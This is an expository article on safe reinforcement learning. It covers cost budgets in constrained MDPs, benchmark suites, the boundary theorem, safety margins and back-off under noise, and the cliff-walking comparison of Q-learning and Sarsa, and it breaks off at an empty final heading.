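# Safe reinforcement learning when the unsafe region lies next to the highest reward

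## Rewards, costs and budgets in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid behaviour that its designer has ruled out. These two aims can conflict. In one simulated task, a robot earns reward for running along a circle on the floor, but part of the circle lies beyond a wall. The robot can pass through the wall, but doing so counts as unsafe. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a task of this kind in its collection of test environments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots the paths of two agents on a similar task. The agent that had learned from reward alone circled at the rewarded radius, outside the boundary, for the whole episode, while the one that had learned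 under a limit on unsafe behaviour ran a tighter loop inside the boundary.

The agent collects less reward on the tighter loop, partly because the wall leaves no permitted path that follows the whole circle. The learning method may also reduce the reward, if it leads the agent to run a smaller loop than the wall requires. Separating these two losses requires some definitions.

### The constrained Markov decision process

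At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for the robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run of the task. The return J_r(π) is the total reward the agent receives in an episode when it follows π, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

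The designer also declares certain states forbidden or costly, and these form the unsafe set. A second signal, the cost, records unsafe behaviour separately from the reward. In its simplest form the cost is 1 on every step at which the agent does something unsafe and 0 on every other step. J_c(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and the designer sets a cost budget d, the largest value of J_c(π) that a policy may have. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy that will

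maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Many papers discount later rewards and costs but report results as undiscounted totals per episode. Tomilin and colleagues state the cost limit for every starting state, while others average over starting states.

Much of the benchmark work sets a cost budget of d = 25. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, uses episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, so the budget allows an average of one unsafe step in forty. How strict the same budget is depends on the episode length and how cost is measured. In CRAX, episodes run from 200 to 2,000 steps, so the budget allows an average cost per step of between 0.125 and 0.0125, and some costs grow with the depth of the intrusion instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

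A simpler approach uses no budget and subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, so the agent maximises J_r(π) − w·J_c(π) for some weight w. Ray and colleagues object that a designer who knows how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable cannot work out the matching w without first training an agent. If w is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer specifies the tolerable amount directly. A budget also suits safety requirements because they usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

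Critics of the constrained approach point out that someone still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it can make the agent unsafe, just as an error in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn cost functions, like reward functions, from human data, and that a rule against hitting people is likely to carry over between tasks. This only partly answers the criticism, because a learned cost function can also be wrong. The problem hardly arises in the environments discussed here, because the designer defines the unsafe set exactly.

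Four families of method recur in the literature, and *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes most of them. Fixed-penalty methods use the constant weight w and an ordinary learning algorithm. Lagrangian methods make the weight a variable, the Lagrange multiplier, and raise it when the measured cost is above the budget and lower it when the cost is below. Trust-region methods, of which Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is the best known, limit each update to a small change in the policy and choose the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. Safety filters check each action the policy proposes and replace it if it could lead to an unsafe state, often with the nearest action that a model classes as safe.

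### What "safe" can mean

The word "safe" covers requirements of very different strictness. The CMDP's budget limits expected cost, which is an average over episodes. If each step in the unsafe set has a cost of 1, a policy that spends 100 steps there in one episode out of four, and none in the other three, meets a budget of 25.

A stricter requirement allows the final policy no unsafe step at all. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint and sort them by whether they limit an average or must hold with probability 1. A per-step version of the strict kind reads

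P[c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ] = 1 at every step h,

where c is the cost of taking action a_h in state s_h and ξ is a threshold. With a 0-or-1 cost and ξ = 0, this rules out every unsafe step. A CMDP with a budget of exactly zero comes to the same thing, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero.

A limit on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step falls between the two extremes. This probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the formulations. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1%. The usual benchmark budget of 25 does not limit the probability at all, because no probability exceeds 1, so an agent that meets this budget may still enter the unsafe set in every episode.

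Wachi and colleagues note that formulations whose constraints must hold with probability 1 usually yield lower reward. A tighter constraint leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best remaining policy can be no better than before and is often worse. The best achievable return can therefore differ between two methods that must meet different safety requirements, even on the same task.

The requirement can also cover training, so that the agent never takes an unsafe step while it learns. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to be safe once learning has converged, which usually use a cumulative budget, from those that try to guarantee safety throughout training, which typically use per-step constraints. Violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expect poor simulators to force some training into the real world, where violations would do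 harm. They also concede that an agent with no model of its environment and no memory of past experience has to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

Violations during training need their own measure. Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode stayed within the budget. Tomilin and colleagues count only the cost above the budget, averaged over training and expressed as a fraction of d. Suppose that the cost per episode alternates between 0 and 50 throughout training. The cost rate is then exactly 0.025, which meets the limit, but the measure of excess is 0.5, an average overshoot of half the budget. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the cost rate but prefer it because it counts every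 unsafe event, including those within the budget.

Results for the final policy can hide budget violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods through training on a CRAX task that sets a speed limit for a humanoid robot. Three of them went over the budget along the way, although all four ended within it. Most published comparisons concern the mildest combination, a budget on expected cost that only the final policy has to meet.

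### The benchmark suites

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of simulated environments. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019, has three robots: a point that turns and moves, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo". Each robot can reach a goal, press a button or push a box, among obstacles that include hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". The suite has 18 environments with constraints and nine without, and it rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

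Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium to succeed Safety Gym, partly because Safety Gym depended on *mujoco-py*, software whose maintenance ended after 2021, and offered few robots and tasks and only rudimentary camera images. The new suite keeps the older robots, adds a racing car and an ant, and introduces tasks in which a running robot must respect a speed limit. It also makes circle running a full task, which Safety Gym had included only as a debugging aid. Other environments involve several agents or provide only camera images as input. An accompanying library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms, which Ji and colleagues analysed across 54 environments.

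CRAX, a benchmark suite from June 2026, runs much faster than Safety-Gymnasium. Safety-Gymnasium runs most of its simulations on CPUs, and Tomilin and colleagues measured its top speed at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second on three tasks. CRAX runs both simulation and learning on a GPU and reached between 340,000 and about a million steps per second on the same tasks. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that an evaluation that takes two weeks on CRAX would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, eight robot bodies and seven safe-learning methods. Some of the tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but they deliberately made most of these harder, so CRAX scores are generally not comparable with published scores on the original tasks.

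### The price of the constraint and the learning shortfall

A constraint affects the highest achievable reward only if it is binding, meaning that the best unconstrained policy would break it. Some constraints in the benchmarks are not binding. At the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, one where a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling and one where a two-legged walker must step around hazards, an agent that ignored cost still finished within the budget of 25. Differences in return between methods on those tasks therefore don't come from a conflict between reward and safety. On the easiest circle task, by contrast, the same kind of agent had a cost of 45.

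For comparison, researchers train a policy on reward alone, called the unconstrained reference, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used general-purpose algorithm. They use its return to estimate how much reward an agent can earn when it ignores safety costs.

Write π* for the best policy of all, π_d for the best policy within the budget d, and π̂ for the safe policy that a method actually learns. Two differences then account for the whole loss:

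price of the constraint = J_r(π*) − J_r(π_d)

learning shortfall = J_r(π_d) − J_r(π̂)

Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 100, the best safe policy earns 80, and the learned safe policy earns 65. The safety constraint accounts for 20 of the lost reward, and the learning algorithm accounts for the other 15. A better algorithm could recover the 15, but no algorithm can recover the 20 while respecting the budget. Only a larger budget or a different task would change that loss.

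Benchmarks seldom separate the return lost to the constraint from the return the method failed to collect. Ji and colleagues divide each return by PPO's, so if PPO had found the best policy in this example, the learned policy would score 0.65. A reader could not tell from that score how much of the missing 0.35 was due to each.

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policies, neither π* nor π_d is known, so researchers have to estimate the price and the shortfall from the policies they have trained. PPO stands in for π*, and the best compliant policy that any method has found can stand in for π_d. Both substitutes tend to earn less than the policies they replace. If PPO earns 90 out of a possible 100, the best compliant policy found earns 75 out of a possible 80, and the policy being evaluated earns 65, the estimated price is 15 and the estimated shortfall is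 10. The true values are 20 and 15. Noise aside, the shortfall can't be overestimated in this way, because the true best safe policy is at least as good as the best one found. The price can be overestimated or underestimated. If PPO had reached the full 100, the estimated price would have been 25.

The comparison also works only for policies that stay within the budget. A policy that exceeds it can get a higher return than π_d and so seem to have no shortfall. Ray and colleagues therefore rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns.

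These errors can be large. On the easiest level of the CRAX task of pushing a block past hazards, PPO earned 64.5 in the main experiments. In a separate test of settings, Tomilin and colleagues ran a Lagrangian version of PPO with a smaller value of the parameter that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It earned 81.2 at a cost of 24.9, within the budget. Taken literally, the two returns imply that the safety constraint raised the best achievable return, which is impossible because π* by definition earns at least as much as any safe policy. PPO's return was not close to the best available. With the parameter at its standard value, the Lagrangian method earned 25.3 at almost the same cost, so it fell at least about 56 points short of the best safe return. Changing that one setting, which has nothing to do with safety, recovered those points.

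## Why the best safe policy lies at the limit, and what that costs

Researchers seldom know π_d, the best policy within the budget, but they do know that it uses the whole budget when the constraint is binding. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions. On such a task, an agent that finishes below its budget has given up some return. The amount depends on how much return each unit of budget adds and, if the agent cannot control its position exactly, on how far it has to keep from the unsafe set.

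### The boundary theorem

The theorem assumes that at least one policy meets the budget and that no policy with the highest possible return does. Every policy that is best within the budget then has J_c = d.

Suppose a task offers three policies. Policy A has an expected cost of 0 and an expected return of 10. Policy B has a cost of 25 and a return of 50. Policy C has a cost of 60 and a return of 64. If the cost budget is 40, C exceeds the limit, and B is the best single policy but leaves 15 units of the budget unused. The agent can use them by choosing at random before each episode, following C with probability 3/7 and B otherwise. Its expected cost is then exactly 40, and its expected return rises from 50 to 56.

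The general proof uses the same mixture:

1. Suppose that π_d is best within the budget but has budget to spare, so J_c(π_d) < d. Let π* be a policy with the highest return of all. By assumption, J_c(π*) > d.
2. The return of π* must be strictly higher than that of π_d. If the two were equal, π_d would have the highest return of all and also meet the budget, which the assumptions rule out.
3. Let the agent follow π* with probability p and π_d otherwise. Its expected return is (1 − p)·J_r(π_d) + p·J_r(π*), which exceeds J_r(π_d) for every p above 0.
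4. Its expected cost is (1 − p)·J_c(π_d) + p·J_c(π*). This stays within d as long as p is no larger than (d − J_c(π_d)) / (J_c(π*) − J_c(π_d)), and that ratio is above 0 because π_d had budget to spare.
5. Some mixture therefore meets the budget and earns more than π_d, which contradicts the claim that π_d was best.

An agent that tosses a coin has to remember the result for the whole episode, but the theorem concerns stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. Fan and colleagues resolve this mismatch with occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how much of its time, with later steps discounted, the agent spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, and any mixture of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In each state, that policy picks each action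 in proportion to the time the mixture spends on it there. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would generally give a different result, because it would weight both policies equally even in states that one of them rarely visits.

The second assumption fails on the easy CRAX tasks where a reward-only agent stayed within the budget of 25, so unused budget on those tasks doesn't indicate lost return. The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent that drives into a hazard, sits there for 25 steps and then does nothing useful also uses its whole budget.

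### Where the theorem can fail

The proof works only if the agent can use the mixture. If the agent in the example could follow only A, B or C and could not randomise between them, the best policy within a budget of 40 would be B, which leaves 15 units unused. The theorem can fail in this way for any restricted class of policies.

In deep reinforcement learning, the class consists of the policies that a particular neural network can represent. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one within the budget. Otherwise it may not hold. For example, a network that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles may be unable to represent a random choice between a route around a hazard and a route through it, because at the point where the routes divide, the middle of the curve would be an angle between the two.

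*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) bounds how much a nearly adequate network loses. Suppose that, for every policy, the network can match the action probabilities in each state to within a total error of ε. The occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.99, small errors in each state can therefore add up to at most 100ε. Paternain and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently expressive network loses arbitrarily little. This result covers only what a network can represent. Training may still settle on a much worse policy, and that loss belongs to the learning shortfall.

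A limit on every episode also breaks the argument, even with unlimited freedom in the choice of policy. If C costs exactly 60 each time the agent follows it, then three episodes in seven exceed 40, and a rule that no episode may exceed 40 forbids the mixture. In *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, Bingham (2026) studies this difference outside safe reinforcement learning, for a decision-maker who pays for medical tests out of a fixed budget and wants as much information as possible. He compares the best value under a budget that holds on average with the best value under one that holds every time. The gap is at most the difference in value between the two policies being mixed, whose costs lie on either side of the budget. In the example that bound is 64 − 50 = 14, and the actual gap is 56 − 50 = 6. The gap disappears when the budget equals the cost of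 one of the policies.

### The edge of the unsafe set and the limit of the budget

The boundary in the theorem is a value of expected cost. It differs from the edge of the unsafe set, which is a position, speed or angle in the state space, depending on the task, and an agent can be at one boundary while far from the other.

A robot with precise control might run one centimetre from a wall for a whole episode without touching it. Although it is physically very close to the limit, its cost is zero, so it uses none of its budget of 25. A second robot stays well clear of every hazard except one, which it crosses in 25 steps because the detour would take 200. It uses its whole budget, even though it is far from any edge for 975 of its 1,000 steps.

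When the budget is exactly zero, the theorem is trivial, because every policy that meets the budget has zero cost and is therefore at the limit, even one that never moves. A good policy then differs from a bad one only in where it goes within the permitted region. If the best reward lies across the edge of that region, a good policy will usually stay close to the edge.

A robot that sways randomly as it runs will sometimes touch the wall by accident, and more often the closer it runs. Each distance from the wall therefore has an expected cost, so the cost budget also limits how close the robot may run. If the noise is Gaussian, no distance makes accidents impossible, because the distribution's tails never reach zero. A designer then has to allow some small chance of crossing if the agent is to act at all.

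### A worked example of the safety margin

An agent chooses a target position m on a line. Its actual position x is m plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The reward is 1 − (x − 1)², which peaks at x = 1. Every position beyond b is unsafe, and the chance of landing there may not exceed 1%.

A Gaussian variable lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. The target must therefore stay at least 2.326 × 0.1 ≈ 0.233 below b, a distance called the safety margin. The agent's average reward over the noise is 1 − (1 − m)² − 0.01. The noise causes the 0.01 loss wherever the agent aims, so moving the target away from the peak reduces the average reward by (1 − m)².

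| Edge b | Target m at a 1% chance | Loss without noise | Loss at a 1% chance | Loss at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 1.1 | 0.867 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the edge at 0.9, the peak is in the unsafe region. An agent with perfect control would stop at 0.9 and lose 0.010, but the noisy agent has to keep a margin from the edge and loses eleven times as much. If the edge were at the peak, the same margin would reduce the reward by 0.054. It reduces the reward more here because the reward is already falling at 0.9 and falls faster the further the agent moves from the peak.

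With the edge at 1.1, the peak itself is safe, and an agent with perfect control could stay there and lose no reward. If the noisy agent aimed at the peak, it would land beyond the edge about 16% of the time. To keep that chance to 1%, it has to aim at 0.867, which lowers its reward by 0.018. At the 1% limit, any edge below 1.233 reduces the reward, and at a 0.1% limit, any edge below 1.309 does. A constraint can therefore be binding even when the most rewarding state is safe, if the edge is close enough.

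The example also shows that a policy can be at the limit on crossings without aiming at the edge of the unsafe set. The agent's target is 0.233 from the edge, but the agent already crosses it as often as allowed, so moving the target any closer would break the limit.

Benchmarks usually allow 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, which is a 2.5% chance per step if the agent holds one target throughout. The margin is then 0.196, and the loss is 0.088 when the edge is at 0.9. Lowering the allowed chance from 2.5% to 0.1%, a factor of 25, roughly doubles the loss.

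The source of the noise determines how much of this loss comes from the constraint and how much is learning shortfall. If the noise comes from the environment, such as gusts of wind, no policy can remove it. The best safe policy has to keep the same margin, so with the edge at 0.9 the constraint accounts for the whole 0.111. If the noise comes from random variation that the agent's own policy adds to its actions, a better policy could act without it. The constraint then accounts for only about 0.01, and the rest is learning shortfall.

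The calculation assumes that the designer knows the noise is Gaussian. If the designer knows only its standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality still guarantees that the chance of a violation is at most ι, but the margin has to be √((1 − ι)/ι) standard deviations. For ι = 1%, that is 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.326. With the edge at 0.9, the target moves back to −0.095 and the loss rises to 1.20, more than the entire height of the peak. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses this inequality for chemical processes and acknowledges that it is well known to produce policies that operate far from the constraint. The paper therefore multiplies the margin by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. This recovers reward, but the inequality no longer provides the guarantee once the factor is below 1.

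At the other extreme, a designer could constrain the average position and ignore the spread. With the edge at 0.9, a target of exactly 0.9 satisfies this constraint, but the agent is over the edge half the time. For this reason, *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) limits the probability of a violation rather than constraining expected values.

### The ideal tradeoff curve

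V(d) is the return of the best policy within a budget of d. Plotting V against d gives the ideal tradeoff curve, which a method with no learning shortfall would trace as its budget varied. For policies A, B and C, the curve rises in a straight line from a return of 10 at a budget of 0 to a return of 50 at a budget of 25, then in another straight line to a return of 64 at a budget of 60. After that it is flat, since no policy earns more than 64.

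The best return is a concave function of the budget, meaning that its curve never bends upwards. An equal mixture of the best policies for any two budgets stays within the average budget and has the average of their returns, so the best return at the average budget is at least that high. Paternain and colleagues prove concavity for continuous states and actions, also by mixing occupancy measures. The result holds even though return is not a concave function of the policy itself.

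Concavity means that each additional unit of budget tends to add less return as the budget grows. In the example, each unit adds 40/25 = 1.6 units of return on the first segment and 14/35 = 0.4 on the second. Cutting the budget from 25 to 15 therefore loses 16 units of return, while raising it from 25 to 35 gains only 4. A designer should expect to lose more return per unit when tightening a strict budget than when tightening a loose one.

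The boundary theorem follows from the same curve. Because V is concave, it must still be rising if it has not yet reached its highest value, so using any leftover budget would increase the return.

The slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier λ. To see why, consider a fixed-penalty agent, which maximises return minus λ times cost. With λ = 1, policy A scores 10, B scores 25 and C scores 4, so the agent chooses B. It goes on choosing B for any λ between 0.4 and 1.6, which are the slopes of the two segments that meet at B. Above 1.6 it switches to A, because each unit of cost now counts for more than the 1.6 units of return it earns, and below 0.4 it switches to C. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) derives the same structure for a communication problem with a budget: the curve consists of straight segments, and the optimal deterministic policy changes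 at particular values of the multiplier. (The curve there is convex, because both axes measure quantities to be minimised.)

For a budget of 15, λ must be exactly 1.6. At that value A, B and every mixture of them score the same, including the mixture that costs 15. If λ is slightly too high, the agent's cost drops to 0, and if it is slightly too low, the cost jumps to 25. So no fixed penalty weight singles out the policy the designer wants. A Lagrangian method that keeps adjusting λ can alternate between A and B and meet the budget only on average over training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) therefore allows the solution to be a mixture of policies.

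The same survey interprets the multiplier as a price. This is a price per unit of budget, while the price of the constraint is the total return lost, or how much further the curve rises before it reaches its maximum. From a budget of 25, the curve rises by 0.4 for each of 35 more units, so the total loss is 14. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses the multiplier as a per-unit price to analyse how the best achievable reward changes when the budget shrinks slightly.

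Concavity also justifies Lagrangian methods in theory. Paternain and colleagues use it to show that, with the right multiplier, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Their proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. No such policy exists when the budget is zero, because costs cannot be negative, so the theorem does not cover Lagrangian methods designed to allow no violations at all.

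A trained agent usually sits somewhere below the ideal curve, and the value of its unused budget may differ from the slope of the curve above it. Fan and colleagues calculate this value for a small change in the policy's parameters. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of return and cost, the directions in parameter space in which each rises fastest. If the agent changes its parameters along g_c to use one more unit of budget, its return changes by about ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖². This ratio is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. If it is 0.4 and the agent has 10 units of budget left, using half of them would gain about 2 units of return. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the ratio is negative and using more budget in this way lowers the return, so a low cost alone does not show how much return the agent could easily gain. The agent may still be far below the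 best safe policy, but it has to improve in some other way.

### Back-off in process control

Chemical engineers dealt with this kind of safety margin well before reinforcement learning researchers did. A plant usually earns most when it runs at the limits of its equipment, for example at the highest temperature a reactor can withstand. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* states that the economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies at the intersection of several constraints. But feed quality and outside temperature vary, so a plant that aimed exactly at its limits would keep exceeding them. Engineers therefore move the operating point inwards. In *Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control*, Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues (1994) define the size of this move as the "back-off" from the optimum, and they compare control schemes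 by how much it changes the plant's economic performance.

Skogestad (2023), reviewing control methods for the process industries, gives the simplest formula for the loss. If the constraint is an upper limit y_max and the controller's setpoint is y_s, the back-off is B = y_max − y_s and the loss is λ·B, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. Here λ is the profit gained per unit increase in y_max, so it applies to a boundary in state space and has different units from the multiplier on a cost budget.

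The formula underestimates the loss in the worked example with the edge at 0.9. The slope of the reward there is 0.2, so λ·B is 0.2 × 0.233 = 0.047, but the margin reduces the reward by 0.101 beyond the 0.010 that even perfect control would lose. The error arises because the formula treats the reward as a straight line, which is accurate only for small margins. With the edge at 1.1, an agent with perfect control would gain nothing from moving the edge, so the multiplier and the predicted loss are both zero, but the true loss is 0.018. A designer who checked only whether the ideal operating point touched a constraint would miss this loss.

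Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, use a more detailed loss, adding a quadratic term for plants that still have some freedom to adjust their inputs after meeting the active constraints. They assume Gaussian disturbances, as the worked example does, and draw an ellipsoid around the operating point, sized to contain the plant's fluctuations with a chosen level of confidence. For 95%, they extend it two standard deviations in each direction. They then find the most profitable operating point at which the whole ellipsoid fits inside the permitted region. Narraway and colleagues had earlier based the back-off on the largest expected disturbance, without attaching a probability to it.

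Nabil and colleagues choose the controller and the operating point together, because a better controller shrinks the ellipsoid and lets the plant run closer to its limits. Skogestad cites an old rule for this, "squeeze and shift", which is to reduce the variation first and then move the target towards the constraint. In the worked example with the edge at 0.9, halving the noise to 0.05 cuts the loss by more than half, from 0.111 to 0.047, without changing the limit or the reward. Under this rule, engineers put this effort into constraints that are hard and have large multipliers.

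Skogestad also recognises "soft" constraints, for which only the long-run average matters. These need no back-off, because a controller can aim at the limit and let excursions on either side cancel out. A CMDP budget is similar in that a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one. Single steps don't offset each other in this way, because steps well inside the permitted region have no negative cost to cancel the cost of a crossing. An agent can therefore aim to use its whole cost budget and still need to keep some distance from the unsafe region to stay within that budget.

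Back-off has since moved into reinforcement learning. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) adds a back-off to each constraint, so the agent learns as though the permitted region were smaller than it is. The method simulates the process many times and adjusts each back-off until the true constraint holds in the required share of the simulations. The aim is to find the smallest back-off that suffices, since a larger one makes the policy safer but reduces its reward. Model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the plant, also still uses back-offs. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses them to cover disturbances and errors in the model and in estimates of the plant's state, then tests the chosen values to bound the probability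 of violations.

### Why learning makes the margin harder to set

In the worked example, the agent was given the reward, the location of the edge and the size of the noise. A learning agent starts without this information, and it also has to vary its behaviour to discover what works.

This exploration adds its own noise. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) addresses the same difficulty in industrial experiments, where an engineer perturbs the settings of a process to learn about it. To keep every perturbation within a given radius safe, the engineer needs a back-off equal to that radius times a bound on how sensitive the constraint is to the settings. Smaller perturbations need less back-off, but their effects are usually harder to detect against background noise. In the worked example, suppose the agent's exploration has a standard deviation of 0.2, on top of the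 0.1 from the environment. The total standard deviation is then 0.224, the margin grows to 0.520, and with the edge at 0.9 the loss rises from 0.111 to 0.385. If the agent later stops exploring but keeps the target it learned, the larger loss remains, and the extra 0.274 is a learning shortfall.

Near a binding limit, the gradients of return and cost also tend to conflict, so a step that raises the return raises the cost as well. An agent close to the limit will soon exceed it if it follows only the reward gradient, and will move further below the limit than it needs to if it reacts too strongly to cost.

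An agent that avoids the edge collects little data about it. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of crossing the edge at each step, it has about a 37% chance of seeing no crossings in 100 steps. If it sees none, it cannot tell whether its true rate is 1% or 0.1%, a difference worth 0.056 in reward in the worked example. A cautious agent may keep too wide a margin because it never gathers the evidence that a narrower one would be safe.

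Some tasks also contain irrecoverable states, such as a vehicle moving too fast to stop before a wall. In these tasks, the agent has to turn back well before it reaches the declared boundary of the unsafe region.

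## Cliff walking: random exploration beside a drop

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* uses a small problem to show how exploration noise lowers an agent's return beside an unsafe region. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. Its goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Every ordinary move has a reward of −1, so shorter routes have higher returns. A move onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal.

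The shortest route takes 13 moves: one up, eleven to the right along the row just above the cliff, and one down. A route along the middle row takes 15, and one along the top row takes 17. The agent always moves in the direction it picks, but it explores while it learns. Under its ε-greedy rule, it picks one of the four directions at random with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise takes the move it currently rates highest.

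The cliff is the unsafe set here, and the −100 for falling is a fixed penalty within the reward, with no separate signal for safety violations. A fall never helps the agent, because it has to start again. The best policy therefore never falls, so a constraint against falling does not lower the highest achievable return.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa choose different routes

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each move the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, and the algorithm shifts its estimate for that move towards a target:

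Q-learning target: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa target: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the agent is on the row above the cliff and moves right, to a square six moves from the goal. Suppose also that the table already holds the correct values for an agent that never explores. The best continuation from the new square is worth −6, so the Q-learning target is −1 − 6 = −7. The target is the same even if the agent's next move is a random step off the cliff.

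Sarsa's target depends on that next move. With probability 0.925 the agent moves right again, which is worth −6. It moves up, left or down with probability 0.025 each. Moving up or left is worth −8, and moving down is worth −113, made up of −100 for the fall and −13 for the route from the start. The average is about −8.8, so the average target is about −9.8 instead of −7. Later updates carry this difference backwards along the row, until each square's value includes the risk at every square after it. On the far row a random downward move only takes the agent to the middle row, so the estimates there fall much less. Eventually the far route has the higher estimated value at the start square, even though it is four moves longer.

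*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general result that Q-learning converges to the values of the optimal policy, while Sarsa with a fixed ε converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy that the agent is following.

### What a crossing costs

The agent makes a random downward move with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 per step. If it makes one move from each of the ten squares above the cliff, its chance of falling is

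1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22.

This slightly understates the risk. Random moves up and left can keep the agent above the cliff for longer, and it can also step sideways from the start square into the cliff. After a fall, it must restart the crossing. With these effects included, an exploring agent's expected return is roughly −50 on the edge route and about −22 on the far row.

In the textbook's learning curves, which cover 500 episodes, Q-learning's return settles near −50 and Sarsa's near −25. Q-learning finds the better route, but it loses about twice as much per episode as Sarsa because it keeps exploring beside the drop.

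If exploration stops, the ranking reverses. The Q-learning agent walks the edge and earns −13 every time, while the Sarsa agent, if it keeps the route it learned, earns −17. The four-point gap is due entirely to the route Sarsa learned. Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms would converge to the shortest route if ε fell gradually to zero. Sarsa would switch to the edge because falls there would become rare enough to justify the shorter route. At ε = 0.01, the chance of a fall per crossing is about 2.5%, and each fall loses about 107 points, including the repeated steps. The expected loss is about 2.6 points, less than the four points lost to the extra moves on the far row.

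Even at ε = 0.1, the far row is probably farther from the cliff than necessary. An agent in the middle row usually falls only after two random downward moves in succession, which happen on about 0.6% of crossings. These falls lower the average return by less than a point, and the route is two moves shorter. By this estimate, an exploring agent scores about one point higher in the middle row than in the far row, a difference small enough to be hidden by noisy estimates.

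### When the ground is slippery

As in the worked example of the safety margin, the reward lost by keeping away from the edge is not a failure of learning if the randomness comes from the environment. Suppose the ground pushed the agent downwards on 2.5% of its steps. Q-learning's target takes the best action in the next state, but that state would sometimes be the one the agent was pushed into, so the updates would include these falls. Q-learning would learn to avoid the edge too.

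*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) uses a version of cliff walking that reduces the penalty for falling to −50 and adds weather. In clear weather, the route beside the cliff is comparatively safe. Ice makes the agent more likely to slip at six squares near the edge, so a detour through the upper rows is then often better. The learner has to infer where the ice is from noisy weather data.

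The edge route may still have the best average return when the risk of slipping is small. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the slip probability is 0.02 beside the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and zero in the far row, and the penalty for a fall is 30. Ordinary Q-learning favoured the edge. Two risk-averse methods, which give bad outcomes extra weight, favoured routes farther away when their risk parameter was 10. With the parameter at 0.0001, one of them behaved much like ordinary Q-learning. In such a case, a designer who wants the agent to keep away from the edge has to include more than average return in the objective or increase the penalty for falling.

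### How large a penalty has to be

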